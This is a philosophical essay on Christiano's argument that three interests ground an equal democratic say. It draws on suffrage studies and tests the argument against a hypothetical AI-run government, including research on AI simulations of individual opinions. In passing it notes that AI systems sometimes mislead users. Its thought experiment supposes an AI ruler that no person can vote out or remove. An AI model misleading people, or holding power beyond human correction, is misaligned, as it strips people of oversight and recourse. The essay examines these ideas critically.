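# Christiano's three interests behind an equal democratic say, and whether government by AI could serve them

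## What are the three interests, and what work do they do in Christiano's argument?

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher at the University of Arizona, defends democracy as a requirement of justice. He holds that every adult citizen has a claim to an equal say in making the law. An equal say means an equal vote and an equal opportunity to take part in the discussion and bargaining that lead to a binding collective decision.

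Philosophers have mostly defended democracy either for its results, such as peace, secure rights or better laws, or as a procedure that is just in itself, whatever it produces. Christiano accepts much of the case from results. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), a set of replies to critics, he explains that the argument for democracy depends on people needing a state to establish justice and basic security. But he also thinks democratic decision-making is intrinsically just, and he bases that claim on three interests he ascribes to every person: correcting for other people's cognitive biases, being at home in the world, and being recognized as an equal.

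Without these three interests, the rest of Christiano's argument supports good treatment for everyone but gives little reason to care who provides it. They are therefore the natural thing to examine when someone proposes handing government to an AI system that would treat everyone well without giving anyone a vote.

### The argument in outline

Christiano sets out the argument at length in his book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). Ivan Mladenović reconstructs it premise by premise in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice* (2015). A shorter version follows.

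1. Justice requires society to advance the lifetime well-being of all its members equally. This is the principle of equal advancement of interests.
2. People judge what justice requires under certain standing conditions, the facts of judgment: they live diverse lives, they disagree, they make mistakes, and their judgment leans towards their own interests.
3. Given those facts, each person has fundamental interests in having his or her own judgment count. These interests in judgment are the three listed above.
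4. Because people have these interests, it is not enough for society to treat them justly in secret. They must be able to see, with reasonable effort, whether it does so. This is weak publicity.
5. Society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that meets weak publicity. This is public equality.
6. The members share a common world that nobody can cut into private portions, and they disagree about how to arrange it. The only way to treat them publicly as equals in arranging it is to give each an equal say.

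The principle of equal advancement rests on a view about human worth. Christiano calls persons authorities in the realm of value, meaning that they can recognize, appreciate and create things of intrinsic value. Someone who admires a landscape, acts morally or makes a work of art exercises this authority. He defines well-being as the happy exercise of this authority, so a person who does good things only under coercion gains no well-being from them. Justice requires treating relevantly like cases alike, so if there are no relevant differences among persons, society should advance everyone's well-being equally.

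The premise about relevant differences is the easiest to attack, because people differ in talent. Christiano responds by comparing people before adulthood, when differences in productive talent have not yet appeared. Mladenović finds this restriction arbitrary and gives the example of a violinist who is rich and famous at five. He still accepts the premise for the sake of argument, as do most writers who debate the three interests.

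The facts of judgment include bias as well as disagreement. A council member who cycles to work and a plumber who needs a van may both sincerely want a fair road plan and still favour different ones, because each has noticed mainly the costs that fall on people like themselves. Christiano traces this bias to limited experience and limited powers of inference, so people can have it without ill will. Because of this bias, when people differ about justice, their differences tend to follow their conflicts of interest, and whoever gets to impose a view on the rest will probably impose one that favours lives like their own.

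Christiano still thinks that some answers to questions about justice are better than others, that citizens have a duty to look for the better ones, and that public discussion exists partly so that people can learn from one another. His question is how people should treat each other while they search.

### The three interests

The interest in correcting for other people's biases arises because others will help make the laws I live under, and their views of what is good for me and what is fair between us will lean towards their own concerns. I need some way to set my own judgment against theirs. If I have none, they are likely to make laws that overlook my interests.

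A person is at home in the world when her social surroundings make sense to her and she can see how her life and values fit into them. C. L. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, describes this as having "a sense of fit, connection and meaningfulness in our larger society", rather than only in a club or church of one's choosing. Christiano limits the claim to a world of equals, so a dispossessed aristocrat may feel lost in a republic without being able to complain that it is unjust to him.

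The interest in being recognized as an equal is an interest in having one's fellows openly acknowledge that one has the same moral standing as they do. Christiano thinks losing this recognition does very grave harm to a person's dignity and self-respect. In the 2008 book, he writes that people who may not know whether society treats them as equals suffer "a disastrous loss of moral standing".

The interests are fundamental because someone who lacks what they protect is unlikely to do well at anything else. Mladenović suggests contrasting them with everyday interests, though he admits Christiano does not explicitly draw this contrast. Everybody has the three fundamental interests, while everyday interests, such as cheap housing or a quiet street, vary from person to person and often conflict.

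Christiano treats the three interests as parts of well-being, not as a separate value alongside equality. On his account, justice requires society to advance everyone's well-being equally. A government that sets back one group's interests in judgment therefore violates the basic principle of justice, even if it gives that group the same income, schools and hospitals as everyone else.

Christiano developed the argument over two decades. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) he argues from equal consideration of people's interests in the shared features of their society to equal shares of the resources for deciding about those features, including votes. The list of three interests became settled in his later work. In "The Authority of Democracy" (2004) he uses all three to support public equality, and uses public equality to explain why citizens should obey laws they voted against. *The Constitution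 of Equality* introduces the interests together in its opening pages, and chapter 2 defends them as reasons for publicity. He uses them again in chapter 3, on democracy, and in chapter 4, on liberal rights, where he argues, for instance, that a state that dictates belief imposes some people's biased views on others and leaves dissenters in a world that makes no sense to them. In the 2015 replies he names all three in one sentence, along with the facts of judgment, as the foundation of the whole argument. Some lists add a fourth interest, in learning the truth about justice, and Ten's list begins with an interest in truth.

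### Weak publicity and public equality

Christiano explains publicity with a story about a debt. A debtor pays what he owes into the creditor's bank account on the agreed day but does not tell him. The creditor has so many transactions that day that he cannot identify the payment. When he calls to ask about the money, the debtor tells him that the matter is closed. Another debtor might instead hand his creditor the cash in person. Both creditors have received what justice entitles them to, but something is missing in the first case because the creditor has no way to see that he has received it.

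Mladenović adds a case with higher stakes, in which a court tries a man in secret and in his absence for an offence he committed but cannot remember. He never learns what the evidence was. He still has a complaint even though the verdict is correct.

Christiano requires only a weak form of publicity. People must be able to find out, with reasonable effort, that society treats them justly, but they need not notice that it does or agree on the principles of justice. John Rawls asked for more, since in his ideal society all citizens publicly accept the same conception of justice for their basic institutions. Christiano thinks the facts of judgment put that kind of agreement out of reach.

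The three interests first explain why a citizen has reason to want treatment as an equal that she can verify. Suppose a ruling group assures her that it has weighed her interests equally with everyone else's. She can't check this with a bank statement, as she could with a debt. She knows that people's judgment on such matters tends to favor their own interests, so the assurance is poor evidence, and she has no means of correcting the bias. She must also live in a society arranged according to other people's understanding of it. And her position shows her that those in charge see no need to let her check.

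Mladenović objects that friends and acquaintances can treat each other justly without public equality. He gives the example of someone who tells the general public to give a tenth of their income to the very poor because she fears that asking for more would put people off. She gives far more herself and says so to those who share her beliefs. Christiano concedes the point in his replies. Friends and relations can live by norms that rely on how much they know about one another, but strangers cannot, so public equality is above all a standard for law and political institutions.

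No complete body of law could pass the test on its content alone. Even if a government adopted the tax code that best advances everyone's interests equally, many citizens would not be able to see it that way, because they hold other views of what equality requires or think desert or community matters more.

Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) argues that a small number of things can pass: democratic decision-making about law and policy; the liberal rights of conscience, association, expression and privacy; and a minimum of economic resources for all. These make up a framework within which people may fight for whatever controversial idea of justice they hold. A citizen who loses the vote on the tax code can believe that the code is unjust and still see that the process gave her view the same weight as anyone else's. In Christiano's account, she takes up two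 standpoints: she uses the process to pursue the outcome she thinks right, and she also values it as a way for people with different aims to treat each other as equals.

The framework also limits majority rule. A law that takes the vote from some citizens, or strips them of core liberal rights, violates public equality, which is the source of the assembly's authority. Christiano holds that such a law has no authority, and that a court may strike it down if courts prove reliable at identifying such laws.

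### A common world and equal votes

The last step depends on citizens sharing what Christiano calls a common world, a society in which nearly all the fundamental interests of each member are bound up with those of every other. He thinks a modern state usually rules over a common world, because so much in each person's life depends on the same legislation, courts, schools and public goods. In a common world, everyone has a roughly equal stake in how things go overall, which makes an equal say fitting. People with a small stake in some matter would have a weaker claim to an equal say over it.

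Christiano offers the common world as an ideal type, a clear case to reason from. Cindy Holder, one of his critics, argued that a single state may contain several common worlds and that their edges overlap and shift. Christiano largely agrees, and adds that states' own past activity helped to create common worlds. In his account, a common world is sufficient but not necessary for democracy to be intrinsically just.

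A society cannot give each member an equal part in shaping the common world by dividing that world into equal pieces, because anyone who arranged a piece of it as she thought best would be arranging it for everybody. Twelve people who inherit a field can split it into twelve plots and farm each as they please, but they cannot divide the inheritance law this way. If the law lets parents disinherit their children, it does so both for people who approve and for people who are appalled. The same goes for a criminal code, a school system or the quality of the air over a city.

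The power to decide can be shared equally. Each person can have one vote, and opportunities to speak, stand for office and be heard can be roughly equal. Christiano also includes resources for bargaining, which Mladenović calls a somewhat controversial addition. The second role of the three interests is to explain why the power to decide is worth having even for someone who expects to lose. Excluding a person from that power harms her interests in correcting bias, in being at home and in recognition all at once.

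An equal say is compatible with electing representatives, and Christiano prefers representation to direct democracy. He argues that direct democracy spreads control over society more equally but makes poor use of specialized knowledge, and that a process that works badly gives nobody much control. Under representation some people hold more power than others, yet even the least powerful probably have more than they would under direct democracy. He relies here on a Paretian idea of equality, on which an unequal distribution is more just than an equal one if everyone has more of the good being distributed. Christiano insists that this good is political power, so he does not defend representation simply by the well-being it produces.

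Christiano has also clarified his claim for democracy. In the book he describes it as the unique public realization of equality. Mladenović noticed that this could mean either that democracy is the only decision procedure that realizes public equality, or that nothing except democracy could publicly advance people's interests equally. The second reading is open to many counterexamples, since there might be many ways to show people that their interests count equally. Christiano admitted to some sloppiness and chose the first, narrower reading. He claims that when people must make binding decisions together despite deep disagreement, only democracy realizes public equality in how those decisions are made. An alternative to democracy must therefore be judged as a way of making decisions, and producing good laws is not enough.

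### Kolodny's three kinds of interest

The phrase "interests in judgment" is ambiguous. A person might want her judgment to prevail or to have an effect, or she might only want what she judges to be good. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, uses three terms to distinguish these in "Rule Over None" (2014).

A substantive interest is an interest in what a decision brings about, such as peace or a fair share of income. A correspondence interest is an interest in the decision matching one's own choice or judgment, however the match comes about. An influence interest is an interest in the decision being sensitive to one's choice or judgment, so that choosing differently would have pushed the decision in the other direction.

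Suppose Ana wants the government to ban a pesticide that is poisoning her well. A ban would give her clean water, which serves a substantive interest. It would also match her judgment, and so serve a correspondence interest if she has one. She would get both without doing anything if a king banned the pesticide because of a dream. But she has influence only if the decision responds in some way to what she thinks. A vote gives her a little influence, even when her side loses and the well stays poisoned.

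We can use this distinction to test each of Christiano's interests by asking whether a person with no influence over the law could still satisfy it in full. If she could, the interest gives her reason to want a good or like-minded ruler, and to want a vote only as a means of getting one. Otherwise, the interest is at least partly an interest in influence. Even then, the argument must still show that the influence should be equal, since a person can want influence without wanting the same amount as everyone else.

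### The test case

An AI-run government here means an AI system makes binding law and policy for everyone, and no person has a vote or a veto, even on whether the system should stay in charge.

The AI government comes in two versions. In the consulting version, the system asks people what they think through interviews, petitions and meetings, and follows up on their complaints. It may change its plans as a result, but it isn't bound by anything they say. Human rulers have also consulted people without giving them control. In the non-consulting version, the system never asks, and relies on what it can observe of people's lives, such as their health, their earnings and the disputes they bring to court.

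Both versions generously assume that the policies are at least as good as those a democracy would have adopted, judged by how well and how equally they advance people's interests. They also assume that the system respects liberal rights and maintains an economic minimum, because Christiano would condemn a government that didn't, before even considering whether people had votes. The measure of good policy must exclude the three interests in judgment, because they are parts of well-being and counting them would settle the dispute by definition.

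This stipulation sets aside some strong objections. Existing AI systems make errors and sometimes mislead the people who rely on them, which is reason enough for most people not to want one as a legislature. But that objection weakens as errors become rarer. If an equal say matters for the reasons Christiano gives, some objection should remain even when the policies are good. The stipulation does not cover public opinion. The facts of judgment still apply to the governed, many of whom will think the system's laws mistaken or unfair.

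The literature already discusses human versions of this case. Ten notes that people can have liberal rights without democratic rights, as they would under a liberal autocrat, and that Christiano's account allows for this as a conceptual possibility. Christiano considers a dictatorship that keeps every group's interests above a minimum threshold, and judges that it would still clearly violate public equality. The AI-run government differs in how far above the threshold it keeps those interests, and in having no human ruler.

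No country has such a government. The nearest case in name is Diella, an AI avatar that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, brought into the cabinet in September 2025. Diella started as a chatbot that January, and Rama has said that it will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that built the avatar of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there is no public evidence that Diella has begun making decisions autonomously.

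The avatar is still in use. On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralized public purchasing, with a video message from the "virtual minister", 24 Orë reported in *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Rama spoke of Diella supervising the process, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Supervising purchases is far short of making law, which Albania's elected parliament still does. Albanians can also still vote out the prime minister who appointed the avatar.

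## Why would an interest in correcting other people's biases call for a vote?

The interest in correcting for bias is the most practical of the three. It resembles a familiar argument for extending the right to vote, that governments neglect people without it, and economists have tested that argument against historical evidence. Christiano begins with the more basic question of how well-meaning people misjudge one another.

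### Two ways to misjudge other people's interests

Christiano describes two biases. First, people tend to assume that others' interests are like their own. Someone who has moved house every few years without minding may see the compulsory purchase of a farm as a nuisance for which the owners are paid, and fail to grasp what it means to a family that has worked the land for a century. Second, people give less weight to harms they do not feel. A woman can know that lorries will pass under a stranger's window at four in the morning and still think less about that than about a small rise in her own bus fare.

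Both biases can persist without selfish intent, because even a person who honestly tries to balance everyone's interests has only her own estimates of them to work with.

Suppose a district with 100 voters is planning a bypass. Sixty of them, group A, live in the town centre, and the other forty, group B, live along the route. On some common scale of well-being, each member of A would gain 6 from the bypass and each member of B would lose 10, of which 6 is from the loss of common grazing land and 4 is from noise at night. An outside grant will pay for whatever compensation the district decides on, and A's members want everyone to gain equally. But they think of the grazing land as something like their own park, pleasant and replaceable, so they put its loss at 3. They put the noise at 2 because it won't keep them awake, which brings their estimate of B's loss to 5.

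They therefore set compensation at 11. They think this gives B's members a gain of 6, the same as A's members, but B's members actually gain 1.

| | Effect of the bypass | Compensation | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of A | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Each member of B, as A's members see it | −5 | +11 | +6 |
| Each member of B, in fact | −10 | +11 | +1 |

A payment of 16 would have given B's members the same gain as A's. More generally, if each member of A gains *g*, and A's members underestimate B's loss by *e*, a payment they believe equalizes the gains leaves each member of B with *g* − *e*. Here that is 6 − 5 = 1. If the error had been 7, B's members would have ended up worse off than with no bypass, while A's members still believed they had shared the benefits equally.

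The same error can lead a district to build something it shouldn't. With no compensation, A's members would calculate that the bypass produces a total gain of 160 (60 × 6 − 40 × 5), when it really produces a total loss of 40.

B's members have biases too. They may assume that townspeople are used to traffic, and reject a bypass that could leave everyone better off once the grant pays for B's losses. So A's members also have an interest in correcting for bias, and the argument does not support leaving the decision to whoever stands to lose most.

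Real political disputes are usually harder than this example, in which both groups accept the principle of equal gains. Some of B's members might think that nobody may ever take common land, while some of A's members might think the needs of the larger number of people come first. Bias is then harder to spot, because each side can present a skewed estimate as a matter of principle, and may sincerely believe it is one.

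### From a hearing to a share in the decision

Christiano argues from these biases to the vote in two steps. The first is that each person needs to be heard. B's members know what the grazing land is for, and if they can explain it, A's members may raise their estimate from 3 towards 6. In Mladenović's reconstruction, each person must be able to present her own judgment of what is in her interest, so that she can correct others' mistakes about it.

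Christiano has a fairly demanding kind of hearing in mind. He says citizens must listen to one another and treat one another's views with respect, which is partly a matter of attitude and requires more than equal speaking time. He also rejects a rule he finds in the work of Joshua Cohen and John Rawls, that citizens should argue for laws only from reasons everyone can share. He worries that this rule would excuse people from listening respectfully to anyone who challenges their society's common-sense morality.

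That worry bears on bias because the reasons everybody already accepts are likely to be ones that well-represented people already understand. Suppose B's members care about the grazing land partly because their dead are buried at its edge, and A's members find this attachment strange. A rule of shared reasons would push B's members to talk about lost income instead, so A's members would never hear why their estimate is wrong.

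The second step goes from being heard to sharing in the decision. Listeners still judge what they hear with the same biases. A's members may believe everything they are told about the noise and still give it a weight of 2, since information about a harm does not make anyone feel it. They may also suspect exaggeration, because B's members stand to gain from a larger payment. If B has no part in the decision, A's members lose nothing by getting it wrong and may never find out that they did.

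The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks an autocracy that produced just results could show equal concern for everyone. Christiano replies with the stronger claim that, given disagreement and cognitive bias, leaving people out of a decision would imply that their interests were not being taken into account. This doesn't follow logically, because a conscientious trustee can take account of the interests of people who have no control over her. It may still describe what usually happens to excluded groups, which evidence can test.

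A vote does not let B's members correct anything on their own. If all 60 members of A vote for compensation of 11 and all 40 members of B vote for 16, B loses. B needs 51 votes to win, so it has to persuade 11 members of A.

The vote gives B something a hearing alone does not, because it reduces how many of A's members B must win over. If only A's members could vote, B would need 31 of the 60 to take its side. With votes of its own, it needs 11. Those 11 do not have to change their minds about the noise or the land. If A's members are divided over schools, a candidate can combine compensation of 16 with the school policy that 11 of them prefer, and win with B's support.

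This fails when A's members vote together on nearly everything. B is then a persistent minority, outvoted on almost every issue, and its equal votes give it little practical power to correct anyone's biases.

### What happens to people without votes

Comparing democracies with autocracies is a poor way to find out whether governments neglect people without votes, because countries differ in many other ways. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, also calls the evidence "mixed and puzzling", since some economists find that democracy raises public spending and others find no difference in policy. Natural experiments within one country are more informative, because an accident of law or timing gives some people effective votes while similar people elsewhere go without.

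American women gained the vote at different times in different places. The Wyoming Territory let them vote in 1869, and 29 of the 48 states had given women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment covered the whole country in 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used these dates to see what changed when women could vote. Legislators' voting shifted immediately, and local public health spending rose suddenly, funding door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

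Only deaths from infectious diseases that depend on hygiene declined, which makes it less likely that general prosperity explains the result. An earlier draft, Miller's *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), reports that child mortality was not already rising or falling unusually just before the laws passed. It also reports similar effects in states that chose women's suffrage and states that had it forced on them by the Amendment. This makes it less likely that the result arose because states that cared more about children enfranchised women early.

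The history in Miller's draft also bears on whether people need a vote as well as a hearing. Women's organizations were lobbying on child welfare long before most women could vote, and they had some success when Congress set up a federal Children's Bureau in 1912. The Bureau's biggest expansion came in 1921, just after women had gained the vote everywhere, when the Sheppard-Towner Act gave it more than a million dollars a year. Over the next seven years its programme established 2,978 permanent prenatal centres and visited more than three million homes. Miller quotes a historian who says the main force moving Congress was "fear of being punished at the polls". Women had been making much the same case for years, but legislators paid more attention once women could vote against them.

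Miller's results show that when only men could vote, they gave too little weight to something women cared about more. The results do not show that each person must have a vote for her own interests to count, because women's votes protected the children who survived, and those children had no vote before or after women gained it.

Other people's votes also protected the excluded unevenly. Carruthers and Wanamaker attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. But most Black southerners still could not vote, and women's suffrage widened the racial gap in school spending because gains at white schools far outpaced those at Black schools. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, find that growing up under women's suffrage still led to large increases in schooling for children from disadvantaged backgrounds,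 especially Black children, though Southern Black children did not go on to earn more. New voters with different concerns seem to have helped some people who were still excluded, but helped their own communities more.

Later, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests that officials in several southern states used to keep Black citizens from registering to vote. Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether counties with larger Black populations then received more state money. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations before and after the Act, both in southern states that lost a literacy test and in southern states that had none. The states without tests show how funding might have shifted anyway, for instance as schools desegregated across the region.

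In states that lost their literacy tests, the average Black registration rate rose from 33.8 percent in 1964 to 56.5 percent in 1968. Over the next 15 years, counties in those states gained an extra 5 percent in state transfers per resident for each additional ten percentage points of Black population. The average county gained 12.4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of such transfers in the South paid for education, and the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same places.

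White politicians made most of these decisions. No southern state had a Black governor in the period, and Black legislators were few relative to the Black population. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, but in his 1971 inaugural address he said that Alabama belonged to Black and white alike. Cascio and Washington also explain how a minority of voters could gain so much. A politician distributing money for roads and schools can satisfy several groups at once and build a majority out of them, while one voting on a bill has to disappoint one side. The same thing happens in the bypass case when a candidate wins over 11 of A's voters with a school policy.

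Taking votes away had the opposite effect. Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders to study the poll taxes and literacy tests that southern states introduced in the late nineteenth century. According to his abstract, which appears on the politics site Good Authority, disenfranchisement cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent and had no significant effect on white schools.

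The women and Black southerners in these studies gained a legal right and a new public standing. The Brazilians Fujiwara studied already had the right to vote, but many of their votes did not count. Until the late 1990s, they had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot with only written instructions, though 23 percent of the country's adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, a voter in the state of São Paulo had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Officials threw out large numbers of blank and spoiled ballots. The government then introduced electronic voting machines that had a telephone-style keypad, displayed the candidate's photograph, and warned voters who typed a wrong number.

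There were not enough machines for everyone in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below the cutoff and found that the machines turned wasted ballots equal to more than a tenth of turnout into valid votes. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate. He then used the cutoff to study state budgets. If 70 percent of a state's voters lived in the larger municipalities, 70 percent switched to machines in 1998 and the other 30 percent in 2002. In a state with mostly small municipalities, most voters switched in 2002. Health spending grew faster in whichever states were switching more voters at the time.

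Counting the votes of roughly another tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care far more than richer ones. Among less educated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Fujiwara found no such change among more educated mothers or in spending by municipal governments, which adopted the machines on a different schedule.

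Two other studies of the same cutoff largely match Fujiwara's findings on how the machines changed voting. But *Free or fair elections*, another study of the reform, finds that the machines also made the count harder to falsify and ballot stuffing relatively more attractive. Some of the change in policy may therefore have come from changes in fraud. On women's suffrage, Miller has since posted corrected mortality data with a summary that still gives the range of 8 to 15 percent.

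The American findings on women's suffrage may not apply elsewhere either. *What do women want* cites research on twelve Western European countries between 1830 and 1938, which found that letting women vote had a positive but quite weak effect on spending on health, education and welfare. A later study of six of the region's countries found that social spending rose by between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of national income in the short run, and by several times as much in the long run. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that women also lost some of their early gains. This makes sense if Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act in 1921 out of fear, before anyone knew how women would vote. A vote probably protects people only while politicians expect them to use it in ways that could make someone lose an election.

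Even with these qualifications, the evidence supports the claim that elected governments tend to neglect people whose votes they do not need. It gives less support to the idea that votes correct biases. Southern legislators did not need Black votes to learn that Black schools were poor, since their predecessors had made them so on purpose. Wallace had a new reason to act on Black Alabamians' interests, whether or not he came to see those interests more accurately. In the bypass case, a candidate who offers 16 to win B's votes may privately think that B's members are complaining about nothing.

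This may not trouble Christiano much, because people want protection from the results when others misjudge their interests, and a vote can give them that without changing anyone's mind. This also helps to explain why his second step is needed, because people can use power to protect their interests when explaining them has failed. However, none of these studies compares equal votes with unequal ones, so they do not settle whether some people could safely have extra votes for supposed competence.

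### Kolodny's objection

Niko Kolodny argues in "Rule Over None" that the interest in correcting for bias is a substantive interest, an interest in what the decision brings about rather than in having a say. B's members object to bias because it leaves them with 1 when they should have had 6. If the district pays 16, they have what they wanted, whether the figure came from a vote, a careful official or a clerk's typing error. On this view, the interest is satisfied whenever the decision is the best one, and it supports a vote only where voting is a better means to good decisions than the alternatives.

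The enfranchisement studies fit this reading because they measure what votes brought people, such as teachers, clinics and lower child mortality. If a government had provided all of these without being asked, the studies would give nobody a reason to demand the vote as well.

Christiano's work suggests the reply that nobody can publicly identify the best decision. The last row of the table above gives B's true gain as 1, but people in the district have no such figure. B's members say that they will lose 10, and A's members say 5. An outside expert would have to decide how much a burial ground matters, and people would disagree about her answer for the same reasons they disagree now. Christiano holds that democracy has intrinsic value because for many decisions there is no public standard for judging outcomes. An interest in getting the best decision cannot guide people who have no shared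 way of recognizing it, but they can still see whether each of them had an equal part in making the decision.

Christiano makes an exception for basic rights and the economic minimum, which do give people a public standard for judging a democracy's decisions. Infant deaths seem close to this category, since hardly anyone disputes that fewer are better. That agreement helps make Miller's and Fujiwara's results persuasive, but it also means that they are strongest in the cases where the reply to Kolodny is weakest. An economist probably couldn't run a similar study of whether A and B had divided the benefits of a bypass fairly, because she would first have to settle the question they disagree about.

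Arneson's argument is another challenge to the reply. In a passage that Mladenović quotes, he asks what could show a commitment to justice more credibly "than actually doing justice over time". B's members may be unable to check one payment, but after twenty years of such decisions they could look at how their families have fared. This is a fair point about health, income and safety, but it is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a loss. For example, A's grandchildren might think the valley has prospered, while B's regret the loss of its common land.

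Another difficulty with the reply is that being unable to recognize the best outcome does not turn an interest in that outcome into an interest in influence. A patient who cannot tell which of two treatments is better has reason to want a good doctor, and she may also want a second opinion or some way to check the doctor's record. She wants all of these for the sake of her health, and Kolodny can say the same of B's members. Their uncertainty gives them reason to want whichever procedure is most likely to correct for bias. With human rulers, that may well be one in which everybody votes.

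To get further, Christiano needs the claim that people have an interest in being able to see that their interests count, beyond having them count. He makes this claim, and it is the point of weak publicity. But a vote shows people less about bias than the argument needs. A member of B who loses by 60 to 40 cannot tell whether the majority judged her loss correctly, and she may have good reason to think it did not. She can see that her judgment carried the same weight as anyone else's. That may matter a great deal to her, but mainly because it shows how the others regard her or gives her a part in shaping the place where she lives, and Christiano treats those as separate interests.

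Taken alone, the interest in correcting for bias supports the vote as a safeguard. Among human beings this safeguard is hard to replace, because anyone who decided on B's behalf would also generalize from her own life and feel her own harms more keenly than B's. This case for the vote weakens if another decision-maker, such as an AI system, could correct for bias as well or better.

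## Could an AI-run government correct for bias without giving anyone a vote?

People generalize from their own experience and feel their own harms more keenly than other people's. Both of these biases, which Christiano describes, come from having a life of one's own. An AI system has no such life, so it lacks the experience and the harms that produce them.

An AI-run government could also listen to far more people than human officials can. Interviewing 50 million adults for two hours each is about a year's work for 67,000 human interviewers, but an AI system can hold all the conversations at once. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI voice interviewer that talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers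 as transcripts from trained human interviewers.

The consulting version of the AI-run government could therefore ask every member of group B about the grazing land, learn about the graves at its edge, and set the compensation at the correct 16 without giving anyone a vote.

### The competition for attention

Christiano expects people without votes to go unheard under human government. Officials have limited time and must attend to the people whose votes they need, so they may have no time for the problems of someone without a vote, even if she can speak as freely as anyone else.

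This reason doesn't apply when nobody has a vote, because nobody then has an advantage in competing for attention. The history of enfranchisement is therefore limited evidence about an AI-run government. The studies of women's suffrage, the Voting Rights Act and Brazil's voting machines all describe places where politicians competed for some people's votes and could neglect everyone else, so they don't show what happens when nobody has a vote.

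Under a human autocrat, the competition continues even without elections, because the autocrat still depends on generals, officials and rich supporters and has reason to listen to them first. The AI-run government doesn't depend on anyone in this way, since no person can remove it.

Kolodny adds that a sample of the population may reveal a person's views as well as her own vote would, and so may the vote of a relative who sees things as she does. Autocrats could also consult public debate, and an AI-run government would have plenty of it because it respects freedom of expression. These are all ways to consult people without giving them control. If votes help to correct bias only by supplying information, such consultation could replace voting.

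Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may make small samples more informative. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The choices of a random 5 percent of them, about 13 people, accounted for around 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions of other participants' choices raised this to around 75 percent.

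The idea that someone else can represent people without votes is old. In the 1760s, defenders of Parliament's right to tax the American colonies said the colonists had "virtual representation" there, although they elected none of its members. AI systems can now represent people in a similar way. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* describes a 2025 project that used more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted in local budget decisions and national elections.

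Virtual representation works only if the representative knows and cares about the interests of the people represented. For example, white women's votes did much less for Black schools than for white ones. An AI system might do better, but it could misjudge people's interests or pursue an objective that reflects the biases of whoever set it. A person who saw that the system had misjudged her interests would have no way to make it change its decisions.

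### Predicting what one person thinks

Park and colleagues tested whether a model could predict a particular person's answers to other questions from an interview. They gave it the transcript, told it to imitate the participant, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the first version of the study, from 2024, they reported that the model matched participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and excludes survey questions that overlap with the interview.

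| Basis for predicting a person's answer | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same material, with a model also trained on other participants' answers to the target questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

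Demographic details such as age, race and political leaning predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when Park and colleagues randomly removed four-fifths of each interview transcript, so the interview could be much shorter.

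The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with real money. In five economic games that test generosity, trust and cooperation, they were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. An interview may be a better guide to what people say they value than to what they will do when they have something to lose. That is a serious gap for a government trying to work out how much a loss matters to someone.

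In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results on a wider range of questions. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model the person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the participants' own in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins captured the differences between people perfectly and 0 not at all. On a measure of how close the answers were, the twins scored 74.8 percent, barely above the 73.4 percent scored by a model given no information about the person.

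The correlations were even lower on political questions. The twins were also less accurate for people who were poorer, less educated or not politically moderate, which is worrying if a government is supposed to notice interests that powerful people overlook. Switching to other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much.

Some of these faults have shrunk. Peng and colleagues had found that twins tended to resemble a generic model more than the person they represent. Park and colleagues found the reverse for simulations based on interviews and surveys, which matched the person 73 percent of the time and a generic simulation 64 percent. The simulations' accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did.

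The newer model and the interviews may explain some of the improvement, but the questions also differed. People's answers to some attitude survey questions are good predictors of their answers to others. But governments often have to decide things that nobody has yet asked people about, such as whether to build a bypass over a particular field. For those decisions, the weaker results of Peng and colleagues may be the better guide.

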